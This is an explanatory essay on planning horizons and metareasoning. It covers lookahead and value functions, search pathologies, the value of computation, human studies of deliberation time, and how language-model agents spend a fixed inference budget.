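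Their own analysis combines three sources of loss. As the horizon grows, errors in the model matter more and errors in the value function matter less. Imperfect search adds to both. Lookahead is therefore worthwhile when the value function is less reliable than the model, which they think is usual when data are scarce. Without a value function, the error at the horizon can be as large as the largest value of any state.

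An agent may not need to search as far ahead if it has even a crude estimate of what lies beyond its search. The 2023 paper *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* measures how far an agent must search to act optimally. The effective planning window is the shortest lookahead that guarantees the best action when the agent ignores everything beyond it. In the sixteen-path case, the window is two steps. For the effective horizon, the paper's own measure, the agent judges the states where the lookahead ends by playing on from them at random. The effective horizon was shorter than the window in 82 per cent of the test problems.

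### Households that plan like chess programs

A value function learned in one set of conditions may be wrong in another. Woodford (2018), in *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite*, explores this in a model of an economy whose households plan the way programs such as AlphaGo do. A household with a horizon of k periods chooses the spending plan that maximises

u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + … + βᵏu(cₖ) + βᵏ⁺¹v(b)

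where c is spending in each period, u is the satisfaction it brings, β is the discount factor, and v(b) is the household's estimate of how well off it will be later if it ends the plan with wealth b. The household works out the k periods from its knowledge of how the economy behaves, including any policy the central bank has announced. It learns v from experience, correcting it a little each period.

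If conditions stay the same, v converges to the value that a household with an unlimited horizon would calculate, and looking only a few periods ahead then makes decisions no worse. But v cannot reflect a new policy that takes effect beyond the horizon. Woodford shows that when the central bank announces a temporary change, households behave as standard economic theory predicts if their horizons cover the whole change. If the bank promises to hold interest rates down for a very long time, the immediate effects are enormous under the standard theory but limited when households have finite horizons.

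*Policy Options at the Zero Lower Bound When Foresight is Limited* (Woodford and Xie, 2019) models a severe financial crisis in which the central bank cannot cut interest rates below zero. Even with ten-year horizons, output falls only a little more than half as far as it does with unlimited foresight. Households that don't foresee a long slump don't cut their spending in advance, so their short horizons make the slump milder. Limited foresight also makes government spending less effective. Each extra dollar raises output by $2.30 with unlimited foresight, but by less than a dollar with a horizon of ten quarters once the extra spending reaches about 1 per cent of national income.

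They also compare two ways of promising to make up for inflation that falls short of its target. The bank can announce the promise when the crisis starts, or it can have followed such a rule all along. It acts the same way during the crisis in both cases, but if the rule is long-standing, households have already learned value functions that take it into account, and prices fall less. The difference is considerable with planning horizons of a few quarters and minimal with horizons of five years or more. These are simulations of a simple economy, but the reasoning applies to any planner that relies on a learned value function. Experience of the right conditions can make up for a short search in ways that an announcement often can't.

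### Noisy forecasts make a patient agent look impatient

Gabaix and Laibson's model of a patient agent with noisy forecasts, in *Myopia and Discounting*, includes a formula for how much less weight the agent should give to distant rewards. To value a reward t periods away, the agent runs a mental simulation that gives the true value u plus random noise, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to t. The agent also knows what such rewards are usually worth, μ, and how much they vary. The best estimate is a compromise between the two, and on average it comes to

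μ + D(t) × (u − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

Here α is the variance of the noise for one period divided by the variance of the rewards. If μ is zero, D(t) acts as a discount function. With α = 0.1, the agent values a reward of 100 at an average of 50 when it is ten periods away and 25 when it is thirty periods away. The decline is hyperbolic, even though the agent cares about every period equally.

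This agent isn't making a mistake by discounting later rewards, because fully trusting its noisy forecasts would lead it to chase rewards that only looked good. Gabaix and Laibson nevertheless argue that this discounting has no normative weight, because it would disappear if the agent knew more. It does not show that the later rewards matter less.

The estimate also moves towards the usual value for events of that kind, which need not be zero. In one example, μ is 1 and α is 0.1. An event whose true value is −1 then looks on average like 0 from ten periods away and like 0.5 from thirty. A harm that is far enough away looks like a benefit, not just a smaller harm as it would under ordinary discounting, because the agent expects events of that kind to turn out well.

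In one study, monkeys choosing between abstract rewards on a screen seemed to discount the future by 10 per cent per second. The same monkeys discounted very little in a foraging task with the same timing. The difference fits the idea that they had trouble predicting the abstract task, but it cannot show how they made their forecasts.

The result depends on forecasts getting less accurate further into the future. Someone with a signed lease may know next year's rent better than tomorrow's weather, and in that case has no reason to discount the rent because of forecast error.

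### The case for looking deep

Limited computation can also favour a long horizon. In *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022) study an agent facing a decision tree with unlimited depth and unlimited options at every node. The agent can examine a fixed number of nodes before it moves. In the simplest version, each node is worth +1 or −1 with equal chance, and an unexamined node counts as 0. The agent must choose which nodes to examine before it sees any results, and then takes the best path it has found.

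Suppose it can examine 14 nodes. Their method gives these averages:

| How the agent uses 14 examinations | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| One path, fourteen steps long | 0 |
| Fourteen first steps, nothing beyond | 1.00 |
| Two separate paths, seven steps each | 1.47 |
| Two options at every node, three steps deep | 1.95 |

With a single path, the agent has nothing to choose between. It can choose among fourteen first steps instead, but the best of them is worth only 1. With two options at each node, it has enough choice to avoid most of the bad nodes and enough depth to collect several good ones.

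When good nodes were common, examining two options per node was the best policy of this kind at every budget tested, and examining one or three was much worse. With a large budget, searching even deeper works better. For example, an agent that can examine 1,022 nodes sees only nine steps ahead if it examines two options at every node, so it can earn at most 9. If it follows two separate paths of 511 steps instead, it earns more than 12 on average.

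Searching broadly worked slightly better than searching deeply when good nodes were rare and the budget was small. The sixteen-path case is similar, since it has one good path and a budget of four examinations. Breadth also worked better when the agent discounted the future heavily. With a discount factor of about 0.5, anything beyond the second step hardly counted. Depth worked better when the factor was above 0.9.

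These results are compatible with those of Jiang and colleagues because the agents know different things. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote's agent knows exactly where each action leads, and it learns as much from examining the five-hundredth step as the first. If its forecasts got worse with distance, much of the advantage of depth would disappear. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote acknowledge that having rewards along the whole path biases their model towards depth, and that real rewards are often correlated. It is unclear what would happen if the agent could use each result to decide where to look next. They expected this to favour depth even more in their 2021 preprint of the same title, but they expect it to add some breadth in the published article.

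### Rewards just past the horizon

A horizon that is one step too short can be as bad as no planning at all. Suppose an agent can earn 1 per day at home or take an eleven-day trip that pays nothing for the first ten days, then pays 50 on the eleventh and returns the agent home. If the agent plans ten days ahead, with no estimate of what lies beyond, it compares 10 with 0 and stays at home. Replanning every morning doesn't help, because the payment is still eleven days away. If the agent plans eleven days ahead, it compares 11 with 50 and takes the trip. Over 110 days, it earns 110 with the shorter horizon and 500 with the longer one.

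The benefit of gathering information often comes late. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that considers only rewards with one whose objective also gives credit for informative observations. In two test problems, an agent had to make several observations before it could tell which action was right. With a planning factor of 0.9, both planners stopped observing too soon and behaved identically, because their horizon ended before further observations could help. At 0.99, the success rate of the planner with the added credit was 7 percentage points higher in a diagnosis task and 22 points higher in a task of choosing among uncertain options.

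A planner can also miss bad outcomes that lie past its horizon. A chess program that is about to lose its queen may give up a pawn to delay the capture by two moves. If that pushes the capture beyond its search depth, the program evaluates the position as if it had saved the queen. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect.

### Steps that the agent cannot take back

Hammond's sailors learned about the Sirens too late to turn back. Gabaix and Laibson give a more ordinary example, in which a driver judges a pothole to be small and sees that it is very large only when it can no longer be avoided.

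How far the agent needs to look therefore depends on the gap between its last chance to escape and the damage. A driver whose headlights reach 60 metres is safe from a fixed obstacle if the car can stop in 40, even on a journey of 500 kilometres. If the car needs 80 metres to stop, replanning every second will not help. Similarly, an agent that looks three steps ahead can handle a very long task if it can always still back out when the damage is three steps away. If the last way out closes five steps before the damage, the agent will not see the damage until it can no longer avoid it.

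Chess gives some idea of how common unforgiving choices can be. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, sampled chess positions and used deep searches by the program Stockfish to estimate the true result of each. In about 40 to 50 per cent of the positions, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move would change who was winning. Later in the game, most positions were either very unforgiving or very forgiving.

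The risk of making an irreversible mistake grows with the length of a task. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance at each decision of making an irreversible mistake it fails to foresee, it has about a 63 per cent chance of making at least one over a hundred decisions. A short horizon that does well on average may still be a poor choice if that average comes from tasks where the agent could recover from its mistakes.

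### When deeper search makes play worse

Even a program with a perfect model of the rules can play worse when it searches deeper. Researchers discovered this in the early 1980s and called it game-tree pathology. They studied minimax search, in which a program evaluates the furthest positions it reaches and works backwards from them, assuming that each player will choose their best move.

The cause is the way errors pass up the tree. Suppose each position allows two moves, only one of which keeps the win in a won position, and the program misjudges who is winning in 10 per cent of the positions at the edge, independently of one another. In a lost position both moves lose, and the program judges the position to be won if it misjudges either of the resulting positions, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent of the time. In a won position it goes wrong if it misjudges the winning move and correctly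 judges the losing one, which happens 9 per cent of the time. When the program looks two moves ahead, one by each side, the error rate is about 17 per cent for both kinds of position. At four moves it is about 27 per cent, so the program would have done better to judge the positions directly in front of it.

If both moves from a position usually lead to the same result, the errors tend to cancel. If both moves always lead to the same result, the program has several independent judgments of what amounts to the same situation, and the same calculation gives error rates of 2 and 3.6 per cent after two moves.

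According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, a 2010 analysis by Nau and colleagues found that pathology was worst when each position offered many moves, neighbouring positions had little similarity, and the evaluation had few distinct values. Pathology was not widespread in real games, though it did occur in some chess endings and other partial games of chess, and in variants of the board game kalah. Researchers have also seen it in single-agent problems.

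The depth at which games end also matters. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran a program with each of two evaluation functions. Deeper search made the program worse when the function recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it could also recognise wins higher up. Recognising wins higher up gives the program some certain results, so it passes fewer estimates back up the tree.

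Monte Carlo tree search can suffer for a different reason, because it averages results. In the earlier game, where one of two moves keeps a win, the player is winning in all the positions just after the opponent's reply to the winning move, and in half of those just after the reply to the losing move. Two rounds later, the shares are 69 and 66 per cent. The average over deep positions can therefore be almost the same for both moves, even if the program judges every position correctly.

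Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT becomes pathological in such games if it explores widely enough, even with a perfect evaluation. Their proof requires an extreme exploration parameter, about 8,500 for a budget of 1,000 nodes, which makes the program almost ignore how well each move has done. Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in a range of games from the same artificial family. This does not show that ordinary chess or Go programs have the problem, and deeper search has long been one of the main sources of stronger play in chess.

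### Which problems suit which horizon

An agent's best horizon depends on its problem as well as its budget. In the extreme case where its actions have no effect on which state comes next, it loses nothing by always taking the largest immediate reward. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) shows that errors in the model also do little harm when actions barely affect what happens next. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies several features of the problem that limit the loss from a short horizon when the agent's model is accurate. Some are properties of the rewards alone, and others concern how states change.

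| Feature of the problem | Favours a short horizon | Favours a long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the world | Rough, learned from little data | Accurate many steps ahead |
| Estimate at the edge of the search | Good, learned in similar conditions | Missing, or learned before conditions changed |
| Timing of rewards | Soon after the choices that cause them | Late, or all at once |
| Mistakes | The agent can still back out when it sees the danger | The last way out closes long before the damage |
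| Options at each step | Many, with good ones rare | Few, or easy to narrow down |
| Neighbouring states | Unrelated in value | Similar in value |

These features often conflict. A robot with a rough model of an unfamiliar building may face a staircase it cannot climb back up. It needs to look far ahead before going down, but its model is too rough for a long search to be much use. Neither a short nor a long horizon solves the problem. The robot would do better to gather more data first, or to use a value function that gives a low score to places that are hard to leave.

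The features can also change during a task, so an agent may do better by varying its horizon. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that sets its horizon for each state according to how quickly its model's errors build up there. It learned faster than the agents it was compared with. The same robot could plan fifty steps ahead in a corridor it has mapped and only three in a room it has just entered, provided it can still get back out.

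## Deciding how long to deliberate

A robot that plans fifty steps ahead in a mapped corridor and three in an unfamiliar room needs a way to choose those numbers. Choosing them uses some of the same inference budget as the planning itself. Computer scientists call deciding which computations to perform and when to stop metareasoning.

### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of a search as an action with its own expected benefit. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the definition that came out of their work:

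value of a computation = expected improvement in the final choice − cost of the computing

Both terms assume that the agent performs the computation and then continues deliberating optimally. At each point, the agent performs the computation with the highest value. When no computation has a positive value, it stops and takes the action that looks best.

A computation can improve a choice only by changing it. Suppose an agent knows option A is worth 10 and estimates that option B is worth 6. A check is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate for B by 3. The agent would choose A in both cases, so the check is worth nothing. If the check moves the estimate by 8 instead, half the time the estimate rises to 14 and the agent gains 4 by switching to B. Otherwise it falls to −2 and the agent keeps A. The expected improvement is 2, so the check is worthwhile if the time and computation it uses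 are worth less than 2.

This way of valuing computations also affects how a program should use simulated games. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, asked whether UCB1, the formula UCT uses to allocate its simulations, approximately solves Russell and Wefald's problem. UCB1 comes from bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and keeps whatever each pull pays. The gambler expects to lose money by trying a machine that looks worse, whereas a program that simulates a doubtful move loses only computing time, because only the move it finally makes counts. Hay and colleagues therefore class the program's task as a selection problem, in which the aim of sampling is to identify the best option. The program should sample an option that looks second-best more often than the gambler should.

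### Judging each computation as if it were the last

An agent would have to know how best to continue deliberating after every possible result to value its first computation exactly. Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by valuing each step of a search as if the agent would act immediately after it. An agent that follows this one-step rule looks only one computation ahead when planning its deliberation, even if it is looking ten moves ahead in a game.

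In the sixteen-path case, the one-step rule stops the agent too soon. Suppose the agent can examine as many paths as it likes, but each examination subtracts 1 from its payoff. The first examination has a 1 in 16 chance of finding the 20, which is 10 better than going Left, so its expected gain before the deduction is 0.625. That is less than 1, so an agent following the rule goes Left for 10. If it searched until it located the 20, its payoff after deductions would average about 11.56.

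Looking a little further ahead doesn't help. The table shows what the agent expects if it plans to stop after finding the 20 or after a set number of examinations, whichever comes first.

| Most examinations planned | Expected gain over going Left | Expected price | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.00 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 3.63 | −1.13 |
| 8 | 5.00 | 6.25 | −1.25 |
| 13 | 8.13 | 8.13 | 0 |
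| 14 | 8.75 | 8.31 | +0.44 |
| 15 | 10.00 | 8.44 | +1.56 |

An agent that considers the next eight examinations expects a worse result than one that considers only the next one. Searching looks worthwhile only to an agent that considers at least fourteen. After seven failures, even the one-step rule would favour an eighth examination, because a 1 in 9 chance of gaining 10 is worth more than 1. But an agent that follows the rule from the start never starts searching.

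The rule can fail even when the penalty for thinking is almost zero. In the earlier choice between A, worth 10, and B, estimated at 6, the agent might have two checks available, each of which moves the estimate for B up or down by 3. Neither check alone can lift B above 10, so each has a one-step value of zero, and the agent stops however small the penalty. If both checks come out well, B rises to 12. An agent that makes the first check, and makes the second only if the first goes well, gains 0.5 on average before penalties, so the plan is worthwhile if the penalty is below a third of a point per check. Similarly, one more simulated game can't overturn a lead of ten wins, although fifty more might. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) acknowledges this weakness in its one-step method, since an agent may need many cycles of thinking before it sees a significant benefit.

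If its estimates are right, the one-step rule can make an agent stop thinking too early, but not too late. The agent can always stop after its next computation, so the full value of that computation is at least its one-step value, and any computation the rule favours is worthwhile.

Stopping under the one-step rule is safe when failure can't make further thinking more valuable. Suppose each of the sixteen paths has an independent 1 in 16 chance of ending in 20. An agent that examines one path without finding a 20 learns nothing about the others, so every examination is worth 0.625 until one succeeds. If the first isn't worth the computation it uses, no series of them is either. In the original case, by contrast, there is exactly one 20, and each failure makes it more likely to be on the next path. The one-step rule is therefore risky for proofs, puzzles and searches of a shrinking list, where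 most of the reward for thinking comes at the end.

One way to look further ahead without considering everything is to split the problem into smaller ones. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes how Hay and colleagues did this. Each smaller problem concerns only the choice between one action and its best alternative, so it is feasible for the agent to consider several computations in a row.

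### Why perfect metareasoning rarely pays

An agent could avoid stopping too early by calculating the full value of every computation, but as Russell and Subramanian warned, that is often harder than the original problem. Choosing computations is itself a sequential decision problem, and its states are all the beliefs the agent might come to hold. In the sixteen-path case, the 20 has only sixteen possible locations. But if some paths were harder to check than others, so that the order of search mattered, an agent planning its search would face about 65,000 sets of paths that it might already have ruled out.

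*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* reports a proof that, for a standard class of planning problems, optimal metareasoning is "only polynomially harder" than the underlying problem. The extra work therefore doesn't grow exponentially, but it may still be too much for an agent with a fixed computational budget. Suppose that solving a problem takes 1,000 operations and finding the best way to allocate them takes the square of that, a million. An agent that can perform a million operations could solve the problem without metareasoning. The paper concludes that optimal metareasoning is impractical and turns to approximations.

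*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that an agent that is already good at reasoning will probably do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it reaches the same solution with more computation. A little metareasoning can be better than either perfect metareasoning or none. Hay and colleagues used one-step metareasoning to outperform planners without it.

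An agent can be right to use the one-step rule even though the rule is sometimes wrong, if a better rule would take too much computation to apply. Russell and Wefald's program is an early example. They showed that the one-step assumption is "untenable in general", but it let them write an algorithm that used little computation to choose its search steps. In Othello, their program soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips only branches that cannot affect the result. Their program examined significantly fewer positions, although both evaluated positions in the same way.

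### The regress of deciding how to decide

If an agent should choose how to deliberate, it seems that it should also choose how to make that choice. Thorstad gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. The person can also decide how to arrive at an amount, perhaps with a rule of thumb or a detailed budget, and how to choose between those methods. This series of decisions has no obvious end. Lin (2014), in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, points out that people in daily life do stop at some finite point. For Lin, the problem is to explain what makes it rational to stop there.

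Some theorists have tried to follow the series to its limit. Thorstad describes a model by the economist Barton Lipman (1991) in which the decision problems converge, typically after uncountably many steps, on a final problem that includes every way of acting and deliberating. The best option in this final problem determines what is rational at every level below. If that option is to satisfice, for example, the person should take whatever amount satisficing selects and spend no time choosing a method.

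Philippe Mongin (2000) looked for an action that the person would choose at every level above some point. For example, if every level above the fifth would lead the person to save $5,000, then $5,000 is the rational amount and there is no need to go any higher. According to Thorstad, Mongin found that such a solution exists only if the person's way of deliberating gives the same answer whatever the world is like, which would mean saving $5,000 even after losing their job.

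Thorstad also doubts that a long or infinite series of problems has much relevance to a limited agent, because each further level quickly takes more effort to solve and soon brings less benefit. He is equally sceptical of the philosopher Jon Elster's proposal to stop at some level and satisfice. A satisficing agent still needs a threshold of acceptability, an order in which to look at the options and a rule for changing the threshold, and it could deliberate about all three.

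Thorstad answers by separating the levels, as he did with the mother's loan. He judges each decision by its own options, so nobody has to solve all the levels together. On many views, a person faces only the first few levels, because people can't respond to considerations higher up. If someone did face a twelfth-order decision, it would probably be rational to do nothing about it, since deliberating at that level would be unreliable and not worth the effort. Thorstad adds that people don't need to represent these levels to themselves. On a view he cites, they manage their thinking largely through feelings the thinking produces, such as a sense that an answer is wrong.

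This answers Lin's question if an agent can rationally stop deliberating without first proving that it is rational to stop, which seems right. A driver who brakes at the sight of a child doesn't first need to work out that deliberating would take too long. No finite agent could meet a requirement to justify each stop before making it. Thorstad's answer can be used to assess a stopping rule but doesn't supply one, which leaves a practical gap.

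### Fixing the rule in advance

An agent may not need to choose its stopping rule, because a designer or a learning process can supply one. Icard discusses the simplest version of the choice, which some philosophers call Hamlet's problem. An agent has a default action and one way of thinking further, and it should think further if the expected improvement over the default outweighs the resources that thinking uses. Icard notes that an architecture can have the solution to this problem "hard-wired".

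He also explains why the agent can't always find the best rule by reflection. By the time it begins to deliberate, it has already ruled out every program that would have acted immediately. Suppose the quote on the freight agent's rush shipments lapsed as soon as the agent started thinking about whether to check routes. The agent could then get the quote only by accepting it without deliberating. This problem doesn't arise when the agent is choosing a rule for a later occasion, as when a chess player decides between games how to use the clock.

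The designer also has to decide how long to work on the rule, but this regress matters less because the designer's effort is spread over many decisions. Suppose it takes computation worth 1,000 to discover that an agent should search until it finds the 20 in the unlimited sixteen-path case. It would be foolish for an agent to use that much computation on one decision. But if the rule gains the agent 1.56 each time it faces such a problem, the total gain reaches 1,000 after about 640 problems.

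Learning can end the regress by producing a stopping rule without deliberating about it, but the rule may be a bad one. Suppose an agent learns when to stop on problems where each path has an independent chance of leading to a 20. If each examination subtracts 1 from the payoff, the agent will correctly learn to go Left without searching. If it then meets the original case, where exactly one path leads to a 20, the same habit loses 1.56 each time. The agent has no reason to reconsider, since it never searches long enough to notice the difference. Whether the habit is bounded-optimal depends on how often each kind of problem comes up.

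### How people decide when to stop thinking

A researcher can't judge whether a person stopped thinking at the right time without knowing the penalty for thinking longer. In the unlimited sixteen-path case, searching is better than going Left immediately if the penalty per examination is below about 1.19, and worse if it is above that. A researcher who assumes a penalty of 2 can therefore call a person's choice to go Left optimal, while one who assumes a penalty of 1 can call it a mistake. A researcher who is free to choose the penalty in a model can make almost any amount of thinking look rational.

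Some researchers, including Frederick Callaway and his colleagues in 2022, get around this by setting the price themselves. *Approximate planning in spatial search* (Kryven, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. Participants see a tree of hidden rewards, can pay to click on a node and reveal its value, and then choose a path from the root to one of the ends. In these studies, people balanced the expected reward against the cost of clicking, instead of following a simple rule such as revealing the nearest node first. They also used a range of near-optimal strategies.

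The clicks let researchers watch a plan take shape. But unlike a click, which deducts a known number of points and returns the right answer, thinking takes an uncertain amount of time and effort and may give a wrong answer. The results therefore show that people can judge sensibly when information is worth a stated number of points, but not whether they know how much time and effort their own thinking will take.

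#### Thinking time in online chess

Researchers can measure how much time deliberation uses in chess, where time spent on one move is not available for the next. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) analysed 519 million moves from about 12.5 million games on the website Lichess. The researchers ran the chess program Stockfish on each position twice, once with the shallowest possible search and once to a depth of 15. They defined the benefit of thinking as the difference in probability of winning between the moves the two searches chose. If the shallow search chose a move with a 50 per cent chance of winning and the deep search chose one with 90 per cent, the benefit was 0.4. If both chose the same move, it was zero.

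Players spent longer on positions where thinking was more beneficial. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on average when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. Stronger players adjusted their time to the benefit a little more closely.

A player can't know the benefit of thinking before doing it, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit, which was high when a deeper search could plausibly change the preferred move. The expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Even among positions where the deep search chose the same move as the shallow one, players thought for longer if that result had been uncertain. This fits the theory, in which thinking further can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change the move. Russek and colleagues still used some hindsight in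 the calculation, because they took the size of the uncertainty from the result of the deep search.

To measure the value of time, Russek and colleagues worked out how much less often players won from similar positions when they had less time on the clock. Each extra second a player used lowered the chance of winning by more than the one before, and the loss was greater when little time remained. A player who weighed these losses perfectly against the benefit of thinking longer would spend more time as that benefit rose, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and real players showed the same pattern. However, people in many tasks take longer when there are more options or the choice is harder, and this increase also levels off. Russek and colleagues accept that this could explain the players' curve, although it wouldn't explain why the curve also depends on the time limits.

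Other details fit less well. Players were slowest in the middle of the clock and faster at both ends, whereas the measured value of each second implies that they should move faster and faster as their clocks run down. They may have started fast because they had memorised their opening moves. They also played at different speeds in games with different time limits, even when the time left and the position were comparable. Players may learn a typical pace for each kind of game and reuse it, which would be a stopping rule fixed in advance.

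The study cannot show that players think for the right number of seconds. To compare real players with the perfect player, Russek and colleagues had to convert Stockfish's search times into human times using a multiplier they chose. The two therefore match only in the shape of the curve, and players who all took twice as long as they should could produce a similar curve.

#### Matching depth to the problem

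In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) asked whether people plan further ahead when a problem requires it. Participants traced a path through a grid on their phones, trying to collect every "gem" without crossing the same point twice. They had 60 seconds for each of 90 problems. They could solve the easiest problems by always going to the nearest gem, but in the hardest they had to plan at least eight gems ahead to avoid a dead end. The analysis covered 65 people who had tried at least 80 problems.

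Eluchans and colleagues compared each person's path, up to the first time they turned back, with the paths of eight programs that differed only in how far they planned ahead, from one gem to eight. In each of the eight groups of problems, the program that most often matched people best was the one that planned only as far ahead as the problems required. A model that adjusted its planning depth to the problem also fitted better than any fixed-depth model.

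This result is weaker when the models allow for mistakes. Models that sometimes moved at random described people's behaviour better than the original ones. Among these, the model that adjusted its planning depth no longer fitted significantly better than one that always planned eight gems ahead. So the participants may have adapted their depth, or some may have always planned as far as they could but made errors.

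If people do adapt, it is unclear how they know what depth a problem needs before they have solved it. Eluchans and colleagues suggest that people may judge the depth from a quick impression of the grid. Another possibility is that they search one gem ahead, then two, then three, until they find a path that works. They would then need only to recognise a good enough plan. Repeating the search at each depth adds limited effort, because the deepest layer of a search takes most of the work. With two options per step, searching to every depth from one to ten takes 4,072 evaluations, about twice as many as searching to depth ten alone.

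A model can also fit behavior well without showing why someone's horizon is short. In Kryven and colleagues' own experiments, people tried to find the hidden exit of each maze in as few steps as possible. Models with a limited planning horizon explained people's departures from the best route better than the alternatives did, though distorted perception of numbers and probabilities may have played a part. But the limited horizon was represented by a discount factor that gave later steps less weight, so the model can't distinguish short lookahead from impatience.

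#### Looking further or replanning more often

An agent with a fixed budget can look further ahead if it replans less often. Snider, Lee and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (2015), using a touchscreen on which a triangular array of disks scrolled downwards. Participants moved up through twelve rows, each time touching one of the two disks above the last one they had touched. Larger disks earned more points. The study had only six participants, including two of its authors.

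Snider and colleagues compared the participants' scores with those of simulated players that looked a fixed number of rows ahead and replanned at fixed intervals. When the disks moved slowly, the human scores matched those of a player that looked four rows ahead and replanned at every step, and also those of a player that looked five rows ahead but replanned only every three or four steps. At the higher speed, the corresponding depths were two and three rows. This pattern was close to what would result if people added up the points on every possible path, with a fixed budget of additions per step. The best-fitting budget was about 48 additions for the slow condition, which allows looking five rows ahead and replanning every fourth step, and 12 for the fast condition, which allows looking two rows ahead at every step. The match is only approximate, since looking four rows ahead at every step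 in the slow condition would take 80 additions per step.

It is less clear that the participants traded planning depth against how often they replanned. Simulated players score higher when they look further ahead and lower when they replan less often, so several combinations of depth and replanning frequency will always match a given score. When Snider and colleagues examined individual moves instead of scores, they found that replanning at every step was the dominant strategy in the middle rows. The participants may therefore have replanned constantly at both speeds and looked less far ahead at the higher one.

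The same study shows that a player can sometimes score higher by looking less far ahead than it could. Snider and colleagues calculated the score for every possible sequence of depths up to five rows, with replanning at every step and no penalty for computation. A player that always looked as far ahead as it could earned 90.0 per cent of the maximum score. The best sequence used depths of one to three rows for the first five moves and five rows after that, and it earned 93.0 per cent.

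## What AI agents do with a fixed inference budget

Snider and colleagues could find the best sequence of search depths in their disk game because there were few enough sequences to try them all. An agent built on a language model has too many ways to spend its budget for anyone to do the same. The agent runs in a loop. The model reads the task and the history so far, writes some text, and may request an action such as opening a file or running a program. A surrounding program, called the harness, performs the action, adds the result to the history and calls the model again.

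### Where the computation goes

An agent can write more reasoning before each action, sample several candidate actions and compare them, or hand parts of the task to other copies of the model. It can also call a tool to do work that would take many tokens to write out. For example, a short search program can examine a million positions on an ordinary processor, while describing each position in words would exhaust most budgets.

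Whoever runs the agent usually sets the limit. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave agents $300 and 72 hours of working time for each mathematical problem and stopped them when either ran out. For another set of problems, *About FrontierMath* (Epoch AI, 2026) allows one million output tokens per attempt and four attempts per problem. The model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once) and the provider's cap on tokens per minute also limit the agent.

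If the budget is set in dollars rather than tokens, a cheaper model gets more tokens. The software developer Simon Willison gives the price of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those prices, $300 pays for at most 6 million tokens of writing, and usually much less, because the model has to reread the history at every call. If the model writes 1,000 tokens per step, 50 steps cost $2.50 for writing and about $12 for rereading, while 100 steps cost $5 and about $50. Discounts for repeated text would lower these figures. A long run therefore leaves less to spend on each step, unless the harness shortens the history.

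### Planning horizon and time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a figure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It is easy to confuse with the planning horizon, which is how many steps ahead an agent looks. Correcting 500 unrelated spelling mistakes would take a person a long time, but an agent could do it with a planning horizon of one step. A chess puzzle might take a strong player five minutes and require looking nine moves ahead.

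A model's time horizon can also grow while its planning horizon stays the same. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each step completes tasks of about 69 steps half the time. If that chance falls to 0.5 per cent, it completes tasks of about 138 steps half the time, even though it looks no further ahead. Better recovery from mistakes would have a similar effect.

### Is step-by-step reasoning greedy?

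In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents that reason step by step do not really plan. In their view, such an agent follows a greedy policy, taking the action with the highest immediate score in each state. The score might be how plausible the next step looks. If they are right, better reasoning about each step would not help, because the agent never compares where the steps lead.

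The paper proves three propositions about worlds without chance. A greedy agent assigns a score û(s, a) to each action a in state s and takes the action with the highest score, which need not reflect later rewards. For any state in which û ranks action a above action b, there is a world where a leads to no reward and b leads to a reward of M one step later. In that world the greedy agent earns 0 and the best policy earns M, however large M is.

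The next proposition concerns beam search, which keeps the B best-scoring partial plans instead of just one. In a world with B + 1 decoys that each score 1 and a good action that scores 0, beam search discards the good action after the first step. The last proposition shows that an agent that simulates what follows each action finds the reward M and chooses action b. Wang and colleagues call this one-step lookahead, although the simulation covers two rewards, one for the action and one for the step after it.

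The proofs start from a fixed score û and then construct a world in which that score is misleading. If û were an accurate estimate of total future reward, the greedy choice would be the best one, just as one-step lookahead is enough with an exact value function. In any particular world, a wide enough beam would also keep the good action. The propositions therefore don't establish how misleading a language model's scores are in practice, or whether the model is greedy at all, since it can write out the consequences of several moves before choosing one.

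A further result covers agents that look k steps ahead and count nothing beyond. (Here k includes the action itself, so the "one-step" planner of the last proposition has k = 2.) In a task of H steps where no reward is larger than R, there are worlds in which the agent falls short of the best policy by at least

R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. These worlds consist of a series of forks. The two paths from each fork look the same for k steps, and only one of them pays R at the step after that. The agent sees a tie, and a misleading score breaks it the wrong way every time. In a 101-step task with R = 1, an agent that looks four steps ahead loses 20, and one that looks nine steps ahead loses 10. With two actions at every step, that improvement takes about 34 times as many evaluations. An agent that tossed a coin at each fork would collect half of the rewards on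 average.

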